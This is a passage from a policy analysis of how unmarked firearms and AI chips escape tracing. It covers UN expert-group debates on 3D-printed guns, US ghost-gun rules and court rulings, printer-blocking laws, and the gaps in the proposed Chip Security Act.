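The summary also records that some states asked for licensed businesses to be protected and for resources not to be taken away from tackling conventional diversion, meaning the leakage of ordinary factory-made weapons to criminals and armed groups. Mexico made the clearest case, accepting that printed, polymer and modular weapons pose real problems but saying that diverted conventional weapons remain the main source of armed violence in Latin America and the Caribbean. It asked how the group could give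 each problem attention in proportion to its size.

Mexico's argument is strong on present harm. The case for acting now on printed guns rests on the direction of the trend and the UN's slow pace. Experts discussed 3D printing in 2015, and states may not adopt recommendations until 2030. A government that waits until printed guns are a major source of violence would probably wait far longer for an agreed response.

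Ghana and South Africa asked why Africa was absent from the trends Dass had presented, which were based on 430 reported incidents since 2013. He replied that his data came mostly from news reports and other open sources, so Africa might have had few cases, or its cases might have gone unreported. The expert group may therefore know most about the countries with the most active police and press.

### Where governments stand on new rules

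States disagree most clearly over whether to add anything to the existing agreements. Saudi Arabia wanted practical technical discussions that create no regulatory obligations beyond the PoA and the ITI. Speaking for the Arab Group earlier in the week, it had also opposed additional burdens and restrictions on legitimate uses of modern technology. Cuba saw no need for new tools that would raise administrative costs for developing countries. Iran asked states to avoid new elements and terminology that would expand the scope of the PoA or the ITI. If Iran applies that position strictly, it could object even to the definitions that the technical experts consider a first step.

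As a compromise, Switzerland proposed guidance on how to interpret the existing ITI, including minimum marking depths and suitable materials, without amending the agreement. This may be the most promising route, since a government that opposes new commitments could accept the guidance as an explanation of old ones. However, it would mostly help with factory-made weapons, because guidance on marking is of little use when the maker doesn't intend to add a serial number.

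Morocco wanted recommendations that states could apply directly, along with border scanners that could detect polymer and printed weapons. India called the spread of blueprints very serious and asked what electronic measures could stop it. China said it opposed the illegal abuse of 3D printing and modular manufacturing, and supported using AI and big data to strengthen regulation. These positions are compatible, but they leave open what a government must do about a private maker who breaks no national law.

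Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made one of the boldest proposals, urging states to require tamper-resistant marks and real-time digital records for all newly manufactured weapons. Licensed factories could comply at some expense, but a private maker who wants an untraceable gun would not. The proposal would therefore mainly widen the difference between guns inside the system and guns outside it.

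Some gun-rights advocates suspect that the group wants to do more than give technical advice. Shooting News Weekly's *‘We Have Lawyers’*, a partisan account of the June meetings, describes the group as an anti-firearms initiative to develop new international standards. The group's recommendations could lead to tighter national rules on marking, but it cannot impose such rules. Kanu also met the US National Rifle Association before the meeting, a step the same account acknowledges as a positive precedent.

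### The vote on 5 June 2026

The biennial meeting that hosted the expert group ended with a vote because the United States and Iran objected to parts of the outcome document, though not over printed weapons or ghost guns. Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026), by an observer from the Catholic peace movement, describes the earlier proceedings as mostly constructive, with frequent references to both kinds of weapons.

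The United States asked for separate votes on three paragraphs. It thought the language on capacity building should put more responsibility on recipient states and less on donors. It objected to wording that might support considering factors other than merit in appointments and decisions. It also opposed a paragraph on technology transfer, which it feared others might read as an obligation to share technology. Iran asked for votes on two paragraphs that referred to maritime matters, which it said went beyond the agreed scope of the PoA and the ITI. It had also wanted the document to reaffirm that its measures were voluntary and to address "unilateral coercive measures", a term for sanctions.

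Belgium, South Africa, Ghana, Colombia and Nigeria wanted states to decide on the document as a whole. The chair, Australia's ambassador James Larsen, first called a vote on whether to hold separate votes, and states rejected the idea by 94 to 3, with 24 abstentions. Iran then requested a vote on the full document, which states adopted by 128 to 1, with 1 abstention. Larsen announced the totals without naming the state that voted against or the one that abstained.

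The United States later dissociated itself from at least a dozen paragraphs, including some on gender, the environment and the UN's regional disarmament centres. Pax Christi International reports that Iran shared the American objection to gendered language, although Iran's statements in the closing session were about other points. Nobody in that session objected to anything about 3D printing or private manufacture. Brazil had earlier welcomed draft wording that repeated the 2024 commitment to mark and trace weapons regardless of how they were made.

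These disputes could still hold up the expert group. Its mandate focuses on international cooperation and assistance. The Arab Group, Malaysia and Togo want that to include technology transfer, but the United States rejects any commitment to it. At a biennial meeting, 128 states can outvote one, but the expert group's recommendations require consensus. A proposal on printed guns that every state supports could therefore fail if states combine it with a promise of equipment or software that one state rejects.

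The group's next formal session is in 2028. Kanu encouraged states to use the time until then to refine definitions and continue technical consultations on marking. Some states asked for at least one meeting in person, while others preferred online sessions so that specialists could take part from their capitals.

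## Laws that bring unmarked firearms back under control

The UN's expert group will not hold another formal session until 2028, and in the meantime national and state governments are passing their own laws. Governments can require each of the licensed businesses that handle a factory-made pistol to keep records. A privately made gun may pass through no licensed business, so lawmakers have to regulate someone else, such as the company that sells the parts or the dealer who later buys the finished gun.

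| Measure | Whom it binds | When it applies | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating kits and unfinished parts as firearms | Companies that sell them | At the sale | Guns made from raw material or unregulated parts |
| Numbering guns that reach a dealer | Licensed dealers | When the gun enters the dealer's stock | Guns that never reach a dealer |
| Licensing artisans | Gunsmiths | During production | Smiths who stay unlicensed |
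| Criminalising design files | People who share or hold them | Before production | Copies that police do not find |
| Blocking software | Printer manufacturers | At printing | Older printers and other ways of making guns |
| Embedded fingerprints | Makers of printers or their software | At printing | Printers without the feature |

### Treating a kit as a gun

US law requires anyone in the business of making, importing or selling "firearms" to hold a licence. The Gun Control Act defines a firearm as any weapon that fires, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire, and also includes the frame or receiver of such a weapon. Some companies argued that kits with an unfinished frame met neither part of the definition, and sold them without background checks, sales records or serial numbers. Buyers then finished the guns at home.

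ATF responded with Final Rule 2021R-05F, which took effect on 24 August 2022. The Supreme Court later upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), which explains its two main changes. A kit now counts as a firearm if somebody can readily turn it into a working gun, and a partly complete frame or receiver counts if somebody can readily finish it. To decide what "readily" means, ATF considers factors such as the time, skill and equipment required. A company whose product meets this test must get a licence, check its buyers, record its sales and put a serial number on the product. Police who recover the finished gun can then trace it in the usual way.

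The rule also changed what counts as a frame or receiver. ATF's old definition described a single part that housed all of the gun's key components, but many modern designs divide them between two parts. Under the new definition, a part that houses only some of them can qualify.

The rule does not cover raw material. A casting, a printed shape or an unmachined block counts only once it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon, so someone who starts with a spool of plastic buys nothing that the rule covers. Private makers also have few duties. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the federal marking requirements apply to firearms that licensed businesses make or import. People who make a gun for personal use generally don't have to number it, though it must be detectable. The rule therefore affects home gun-making mainly through the companies that supply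 home makers.

California and the Giffords group thought ATF had left a loophole even for those companies. ATF treats unfinished receivers for AR-15-type rifles as firearms only if the seller includes tools or jigs (guides for finishing the part), although customers can buy these separately. *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge* (Stempel, 2026) reports that a judge found this interpretation arbitrary in 2024. An appeals court reversed that ruling 3–0 on 21 August 2026 because California and Giffords had not shown that the interpretation harmed them, so it remains in place.

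### What the Supreme Court decided

Gun manufacturers and home gunsmiths challenged the rule before ATF could enforce it. A Texas district court struck it down in 2023, and the appeals court largely agreed, holding that the Act covers no parts kit, however complete. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 on 26 March 2025.

The plaintiffs had challenged the rule as a whole, so the government needed to show only that the Act covers some kits. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, used the "Buy Build Shoot" kit as his example. It contained every part of a semi-automatic pistol, and in an ATF test a person who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes.

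Gorsuch argued that people often use words like "weapon" for unfinished objects whose purpose is clear, and that a disassembled rifle is still a weapon. The Act lists starter guns as weapons, although they need some work before they can fire a bullet, and this kit took no more time or skill to complete than a starter gun takes to convert. On frames and receivers, Gorsuch pointed out that ATF had regulated some unfinished ones for decades and that even the plaintiffs did not object to this. The majority accepted that some kits need too much work to fairly be called weapons, and it left those for later cases.

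Justice Clarence Thomas thought the majority had rewritten the statute. Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025) quotes his argument in dissent that Congress could have let ATF regulate any gun part, or any object readily convertible into a gun, but did not. The Act's wording gives this argument some support, since the phrase "may readily be converted" appears in the definition of a weapon but not in the clause on frames and receivers. Justice Samuel Alito objected to the majority's legal test and would have asked for further argument on it.

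The plaintiffs also feared that if an unfinished receiver counts as a receiver, ATF might one day treat ordinary AR-15 receivers as machine-gun receivers, which fall under a much stricter law. The government said that AR-15 receivers do not qualify as machine-gun receivers, and the majority replied that nothing in its reasoning allowed ATF to treat them that way.

The majority's argument is strong for a box that contains a whole pistol, but it offers much less guidance on a piece of plastic that needs several hours of work. The next lawsuit focused on that weakness.

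### The Texas ruling of August 2026

The Supreme Court had decided only whether the Gun Control Act authorised the rule. On 17 August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor, who had struck the rule down in 2023, held that its two main provisions violate the Constitution.

TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) reports that O'Connor found the rule too vague because ATF weighs eight factors, and can add others, without defining when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. He also held that the rule burdens a constitutional right to make and repair guns for personal use. US courts now ask whether a gun law fits the country's historical tradition, so the government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor rejected the comparison because those laws were meant to prevent accidents, while ATF wants to trace guns and keep them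 from people barred from owning them.

Schwaar (2026) explains in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun* that the order so far protects only the company Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's members, and only for certain Defense Distributed products. It left the rule in force for other sellers and did not affect state laws. But it covers future members too, so a customer could presumably gain its protection by joining the foundation. If higher courts adopt O'Connor's reasoning, the rule could lose most of its force.

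### Numbering a gun when it reaches a dealer

The 2022 rule also covers unmarked guns that already exist. A licensed dealer who takes a privately made firearm into stock must put a serial number on it, according to ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*. If someone sells a home-made pistol to a shop, the shop numbers it and records both the seller and the later buyer. If police then recover the pistol at a crime scene, they can trace it to that buyer and learn who sold it to the shop, who may also be the person who made it.

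The ITI works in a similar way by requiring states to mark or destroy the illicit weapons they find. Registering AI chips when a data centre installs them would do the same. In each case, officials don't have to find the maker first, because the item enters the records when it reaches somebody who must record it.

Owners can get around this duty by avoiding licensed dealers. A hobbyist may be happy to sell through a shop, but someone who supplies criminals has good reason not to. In most ATF trafficking investigations involving these guns, a private person was dealing without a licence. The duty therefore probably applies mainly to the guns that police least need to trace.

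Marking home-made guns when they pass through a shop still has some value, because guns get stolen from lawful owners. ATF counted more than a million guns reported stolen in the United States from 2017 to 2021, over 95% of them from private citizens. If a thief takes a home-made pistol that was marked this way, the owner can report its number and police can recognise it later.

The licensing system behind this duty is also being challenged in court. The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America versus Jeremiah Micah Deare* (2026) concerns a man convicted of conspiring to deal in guns without a licence. On 19 November, the appeals court held that the Second Amendment's text covers gun sales and vacated an order that had upheld the licensing and record-keeping requirements. It sent the case back to the trial court without striking the requirements down. If they were eventually struck down,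 the duty to number privately made guns would probably end too, because it binds only licensed businesses.

Some states regulate private makers directly. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports that at least 17 states and the District of Columbia have laws on some aspect of these guns, such as serial numbers, possession or 3D printing. State requirements that private makers put serial numbers on their guns close a gap in the federal rules, but they don't make it easier to find makers who ignore them.

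### Licensing gunsmiths in West Africa

Laws on kits and printers would make little difference in much of West Africa, where blacksmiths make guns by hand for farmers, hunters and others. Governments there have tried both banning and licensing the trade.

Ghana's experience shows why a ban can backfire. British colonial rulers prohibited local gun-making, and later governments kept it illegal without official permission. Smiths carried on in secret because people still wanted guns they could afford. The ban also discourages smiths from keeping the records needed to trace guns, because numbering each gun or listing customers creates evidence against them. Nor can they safely tell the police about a suspicious buyer.

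West African states took a different approach in the 2006 small arms convention of their regional bloc, ECOWAS. They agreed to list local gunmakers, enter them in national registers and regulate their work. A registered smith can stamp each gun with a number and record the buyer. Police who recover the gun can then ask the smith who bought it, much as they would ask a factory.

But smiths need a reason to register, because registration may bring fees and inspections and drive away customers who don't want their names recorded. A government can offset some of these drawbacks by making registered sales legal while continuing to prosecute unregistered ones, but only if its officials regularly visit the villages where smiths work. The rules must also be practical for a smith who has only a forge and a notebook.

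Even a registered smith can make extra guns and leave them out of his records. Inspectors would struggle to notice, because scrap metal leaves no purchase record to compare with his output. Progress is also hard to measure, because the register could grow when existing makers come forward or when new ones start work.

### Laws against design files

Several governments have also criminalised digital designs for printed guns. UNIDIR names Australia, Canada, Jamaica, North Macedonia and Singapore among them, and the United Kingdom has a similar proposal. These laws are most useful when police find a printer and designs but no gun.

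The European Commission proposed common definitions and penalties for EU countries in February 2026. Each country would set a maximum sentence of at least two years for illicitly creating, acquiring, possessing or sharing blueprints, at least five years for possessing illicit firearms, components or ammunition, and at least eight years for making or trafficking them. Judges could still impose shorter sentences. Common penalties would make it less attractive to operate from the most lenient country.

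Criminalising blueprints does not remove the copies that people already hold, and the files cross borders far more easily than guns do. Police must also find out who has them. CEASEFIRE, a project that ran from 2022 to 2025 and involved the EU, Europol and INTERPOL, worked on this problem with AI tools and shared databases, among other methods. UNIDIR calls criminalising blueprints a good first step and urges states to make sure their laws also cover printed weapons and components.

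These laws also face constitutional objections in the United States. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged a New Jersey law on gun files, but a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal of their case on 12 February 2026, according to AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026). The challengers asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

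### Controls built into the printer

New York and California have passed laws requiring printer manufacturers to block the printing of guns. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's bill, AB 2047, argues that the state should stop printed guns "at the source" because they have no serial number or paper trail (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026). Her reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since preventing a gun's production matters much more if police cannot trace it after a crime.

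California's AB 2047 passed the Senate 30–10 and the Assembly 60–18 (Stevenson, 2026, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*). By then, legislators had put off deciding how the software would recognise a gun part, which was the hardest question. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that the main requirement cannot start until ASTM, a standards organisation, acts. Existing printers are exempt, so even a perfect standard would take years to reach most printers in use.

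In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026), Stevenson, who runs a 3D-printing news site, predicts that ASTM will never produce a standard because the task is impossible. Many gun parts have the same shapes as ordinary parts, and a model of a hand drill looks like a pistol. This is a good argument against expecting reliable detection, but software might still be able to recognise common designs. ASTM might settle for a standard under which software catches those designs but misses many others.

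False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. Suppose people print a million objects, of which 100 are gun parts, and the software blocks 95% of the gun parts and 1% of everything else. It would stop 95 gun parts and about 10,000 other objects. Manufacturers could reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but then it would miss more gun parts. UNIDIR lists false alarms among the software's current limits, along with its dependence on federal legislation and the risk of circumvention.

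The embedded fingerprints that UNIDIR considers promising would avoid this problem, because the printer would mark every object without having to recognise guns. Police would read the mark only after recovering a weapon. But everyone who prints anything would lose some privacy, especially if governments also registered printer owners.

### What the figures show about the effect

US police reported 27,232 privately made firearms in 2022 and 27,490 in 2023, after years of rapid growth. Comparing the two years is a poor test of whether the 2022 rule caused the slowdown, because the rule was already in force for the last four months of 2022.

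Guns also take time to reach a crime scene. ATF found a median of 1,089 days (about three years) between a pistol's last known retail sale and its recovery. If pistols built from kits take a similar time, most of those recovered in 2023 came from kits sold before the rule. The delay may be shorter for guns made specifically to sell to criminals, but this is hard to know without production records.

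The flat total does not prove that the rule failed, either. Conversion devices doubled between the two years, while everything else, which the rule mainly targeted, fell by 11%. But state laws and changes in police reporting could also explain part of that fall, and ATF warns that the guns police submit for tracing are not a random sample.

In ATF's data, the share of privately made firearms found with people aged 17 or under rose from 3.8% in 2017–2021 to 6.0% in 2022–2023, among cases where police recorded an age. Background checks should make kits harder for teenagers to buy, so the rise suggests that any benefit had not yet appeared among the youngest users. It doesn't show that the checks failed, because the second period includes eight months before the rule and many guns from older kits.

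In California, the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell by 17% in 2025, to 37% below its 2021 level, according to state data in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). These figures imply that the 2024 level was about 24% below that of 2021. Recoveries were already down more than 23% by 2023, so they seem to have barely changed in 2024 before falling again.

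The 2025 fall in ghost guns roughly fits a three-year delay in the federal rule's effect. But firearm homicides in California fell by 19% in the same year, so the drop may largely reflect a general decline in gun crime. The earlier fall is better evidence that regulation helped, because it outpaced the decline in other crime guns, though some of the credit belongs to state laws.

In the city figures, recoveries of one leading kit maker's guns fell while recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose, as one would expect from a rule that makes kits harder to buy but does not restrict printing. Some people who would have bought a kit may now be printing guns instead, but police have found too few printed guns for this to have cancelled out the benefit.

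Conversion devices show that a strict law does not always stop people from making what it bans. US law already treated the devices as machine guns, yet recoveries rose almost ninefold between 2019 and 2023, though better reporting explains some of that increase.

A stronger study would count only guns built from kits and compare states that regulated them at different times. The federal rule took effect everywhere on the same day, so it left no unaffected states for comparison.

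### The case against these laws

Hobbyists argue that the laws burden people who have done nothing wrong. Private gun-making was common in early America, and O'Connor's ruling gives this history legal weight. The Second Amendment Foundation adds in *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF’s Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026) that ATF is regulating objects that are not guns, because the parts do not work as sold and become firearms only after further manufacturing.

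Defenders of the federal rule can reply that it does not ban private gun-making. A hobbyist can still buy a kit after passing the same background check as someone buying a finished pistol. That burden seems modest for a kit that a beginner can assemble in 21 minutes, but it is harder to justify for a part that needs hours of skilled work.

The complaint about vagueness is more serious, since a seller who misjudges what "readily" means could face prosecution. A fixed list of regulated products would be clearer, but companies could alter a product slightly to get off the list. ATF's flexible test makes that harder but leaves honest sellers less certain. The problem would be worse for printer manufacturers because, as Schwaar points out, the new state laws may require them to write into software a distinction that the courts are still arguing about.

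Licensed businesses also have practical objections. A dealer who buys a privately made gun has to mark it with a serial number that meets federal standards for depth and print size, and then answer trace requests about a weapon someone else made. The dealer can avoid this work by refusing the gun, but then it stays unmarked. Licensed gun manufacturers may benefit from the rule on kits because sellers of competing kits claimed to be exempt from requirements that manufacturers already faced. Their pistols needed serial numbers and, when sold by a dealer, background checks.

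Opponents of regulating parts can also say that the police should pursue criminals instead, which existing laws allow. The Wisconsin felon who printed guns in his basement received 46 months in prison, and one of two suspects in the Ohio case received 71 months for offences that included dealing without a licence. But in both cases the police arrived after production had begun, and the other Ohio suspect had already sold at least four finished guns.

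## AI chips that no export-control scheme requires to be registered

Rules on privately made firearms mostly apply when a company sells a kit, a dealer takes in a gun or somebody begins to 3D-print one. The main US proposal for tracking AI chips would apply when a chip moves abroad or changes hands there. It would therefore not cover chips that never cross a border, including those that China makes for itself and those that American companies use in the United States.

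Any chip-tracking scheme needs a definition of the chips it covers, a way to tell chips apart, someone required to report each chip's location, and an authority that can check the reports. The proposed Chip Security Act covers most of this in detail but contains no rule on numbering. It relies on whatever identifiers the makers already use.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, sponsored the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he offered a detailed version, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defence bill. The amendment defines the chips by their US export-control categories, chiefly 3A090 for advanced computing chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, and adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It covers only products designed or marketed for data centres,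 and excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic.

Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that Commerce names. Despite its name, the mechanism need not be inside the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

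- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the customer said the chips would be.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that controls their operation, repair and disposal, or from another company that Commerce considers reliable.
- "Ping-based" location checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server.
- Another method that Commerce finds convincing.

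A ping puts an upper limit on a chip's distance from the server because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. But the operator could let a different device answer from the approved site, so the server must also recognise the individual chip, for example by a secret key that nobody can copy.

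The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Audits and company statements need no new technology, so the dispute over feasibility is mostly about pings.

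Commerce would have wide discretion. It would first have to study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, but it would not have to require more than it recommends, and it could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could not use the Act to require a remote "kill switch" or a location check that needs hardware changes.

The part of the bill closest to a register is also discretionary. Commerce "may" keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current user, and may require designers, manufacturers, sellers and others to supply the information. US gun dealers, by contrast, must keep records. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with current enforcement and might later help states verify a treaty. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's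 wording supports the claim that the record is optional.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrive. This matters most for a stock count, because a company that knows the date can borrow chips to fill a gap or remove chips it never declared.

Successive drafts have become weaker. The committee version of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce to make companies report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be. The June text says only that Commerce's final rule "may" include that duty. Commerce would have two years to assess improved mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they could take about four years to arrive.

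### Whether any duty starts before export

The original bill of May 2025, which the House China Select Committee published, would have required within 180 days that each chip be fitted with location verification before export. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received that August allowed a year but still required verification before export. The June 2026 text drops that requirement and would let a company comply through audits at the foreign data centre, which can only happen after the chip arrives.

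The June text also rules out applying any of its requirements to chips in the United States. Commerce could demand information from designers and manufacturers only about chips "being exported" or transferred abroad. A company that chose pings would have to prepare its software before shipping, but no legal duty would begin when a chip was made.

A register built this way would record exports but not production, and exports are only one of the figures inspectors need to account for a company's chips. If a company makes 100 chips and declares 20 for export, the register would cover those 20, and the other 80 would appear only in the company's own records.

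### What is law and what is still proposed

On 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was still a bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 on 26 March (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). By mid-July, senators reportedly planned to include it in their version of the defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, a Republican who supports the Act). This could help it become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

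Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved the plan on 3 December. He was the last legislator whose approval it needed. Congressional leaders had not yet released the combined text, so the final duties may differ from those in the June version. The package also includes a bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and another that would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

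Passage looked likely but not certain. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

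The export controls already in force, set by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), mainly govern who may receive chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that since 15 January 2026 BIS has reviewed licence applications for certain AI chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers also need a licence to supply a Chinese-headquartered company outside China. That rule dates from 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*.

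BIS tightened its controls further with an interim final rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears they will be diverted from there. Shipments to qualifying US-headquartered companies in those five countries are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

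Licences and reports show BIS who was supposed to receive how many chips, but not where each chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act is meant to fill that gap, and Nvidia has started to fill part of it privately. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. But Nvidia can change its sales terms more easily than Congress can change a law, and the terms do not bind other chipmakers.

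### Which chips the Act would leave out

The table applies the June 2026 text to some typical cases.

| Chip | Would the duty reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-centre chip shipped from the US to Malaysia | Yes | A company exports it |
| The same chip in a US data centre | No | The text excludes chips in the United States |
| Cloud company's custom chip in its own US data centre | No | The same exclusion applies |
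| The same custom chip in the company's foreign data centre | Yes, if it falls in a covered category | Export does not require a sale |
| Gaming card used in a foreign data centre | No | Its maker did not design or market it for data centres |
| Data-centre chip already abroad when the rules start | Probably only after a further transfer | The duty depends on export, re-export or transfer |
| Huawei Ascend chip made and installed in China | Not in practice | Huawei reports nothing to Commerce |

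Google and Amazon design their own custom AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Each company can install its chips in its own data centres and rent out the computing power without selling any chips. However, large cloud companies also have data centres abroad, and moving a chip to one of these counts as an export or re-export under US law even if the owner stays the same.

The Act would therefore cover a cloud company's chips abroad but not those in the United States. For the chips abroad, the company could probably use periodic statements, because it already runs, repairs and disposes of them itself. Commerce would then depend heavily on the company's own inventory, although it could also verify ownership and location directly. The inventory may well be accurate, since cloud companies have good commercial reasons to know where their expensive chips are, but it would remain private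 unless Commerce collected it.

Chinese companies such as Huawei and Cambricon are outside the registration schemes for a different reason. They sell mostly within China and do not seek US permission, so the Commerce Department receives no licence applications or export reports showing what they have made. If Congress extended the reporting duty to domestic chips, American cloud companies would have to comply, but Huawei would have little reason to do so, however broadly Congress wrote the law.

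The bill's waiver clause addresses this competition, referring to foreign chips "not covered by the requirements of this section". Commerce could suspend the Act's requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of such chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A growing supply of unregistered Chinese chips could therefore lead Commerce to lift the requirements for American chips as well.

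Smuggling is a problem even for chips that the Act covers. Someone who buys a server in Texas and secretly ships it to China has exported it, so the duty legally applies, but a smuggler will not arrange audits. The rule that US gun dealers must put serial numbers on home-made guns has the same weakness, since people who supply criminals avoid dealers. Location software would work better against smuggling if Nvidia installed it on every chip, including those sold in the United States, but the Act would not require that.

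### The numbers that makers already use

Chips outside the Act still have identifiers, unlike most home-made guns. Huawei's documentation for npu-smi, the command-line tool for managing Ascend hardware, describes commands that display a board's serial number and an identifier for the die. Nvidia's similar tool, nvidia-smi, also displays serial numbers. Makers have ordinary reasons to number their products, such as handling warranty claims and finding other products from a faulty batch.

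Of the two Ascend numbers, the board number is less permanent, because a repair workshop can replace the circuit board that holds the chip. An official who recorded only that number might then count the repaired chip as a new one. The die identifier stays with the silicon, but each Ascend 910C package has two logic dies. A register would therefore need to link both die numbers to the package and update the board number after repairs.

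An outsider also has to trust Huawei's software, which reports the numbers, so inspectors might want to compare them with labels on the hardware or with records from the factory that made the dies. Inspectors could easily check for duplicates if they had the whole list, but it would be much harder if they saw only a few machines.

Chips have no equivalent of the ITI, so even a reliable serial number is of little use to another country unless Huawei chooses to answer questions about it. The Chip Security Act would not change this, even for American chips. Any record would belong to the US Commerce Department, and the bill makes no provision for sharing it with other governments, so an exported Nvidia chip with such a record could still be effectively unregistered for every other country.

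### A Chinese chip with foreign parts

The most important components of a "domestic" chip can be made elsewhere. In 2025, the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C, which Huawei designed and sold as its own, and found logic dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

The closest firearm equivalent is a gun that someone assembles from factory-made parts. The finished chip may not appear in any shared register, but several companies have records of its components. TSMC knows how many dies it made from a given design and which customer ordered them, and memory makers have sales records. An investigator who obtained these records could learn something about Huawei's output without Huawei's help.

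TSMC's records may not identify the real buyer. US restrictions have kept TSMC from openly making such dies for Huawei since 2020, so another company must have acted as an intermediary at some point. The records would show which customer placed the order, just as a successful gun trace normally ends with the first retail buyer. Investigators would then have to find out how the dies reached Huawei.

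BIS has tried to close this route by regulating factories. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the controlled 3A090 category if the chip's designer is not on an approved or authorised list. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrows the ways factories and packaging companies can overcome that presumption. This should make it harder to hide an order behind an unfamiliar customer, at least at factories that follow US rules, but it will have much less effect on dies from Chinese factories that already work with Huawei.

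The Chip Security Act would not require a company that only manufactures chips for others to provide a security mechanism, although Commerce could ask it for information about chips being exported. This is reasonable for American exports, since Nvidia knows its customers better than TSMC does. It is less helpful for a chip like the 910C, because the factory may be the only company in the supply chain willing to answer questions.

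### The US guidance on using Ascend chips

The US government has also tried to discourage the use of Chinese AI chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, issued on 13 May 2025, warned companies in the United States and abroad that using certain Chinese chips could break US law. It named three Huawei products, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, as examples.

BIS thinks that Chinese companies probably design their advanced chips with American software or have them made on equipment that depends on American technology. US export rules would then apply to the chips even if no American handled them. The designer would probably have needed a US licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. A separate licence requirement may apply if certain blacklisted companies took part. If nobody obtained the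 licences, the chip came from an illegal transaction. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows about such a violation from buying, using, storing, transporting or servicing the controlled item.

Chinese origin is therefore not an offence in itself, but BIS treats it as grounds to presume illegality. The presumption covers every category 3A090 chip designed by a company headquartered in China, wherever the chip is made. A buyer can rebut it by confirming with the supplier that BIS authorised the earlier steps, but few suppliers are likely to have such an authorisation. The law firm Freshfields concluded in *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the guidance effectively requires a licence for any use of the chips. Violators risk fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges.

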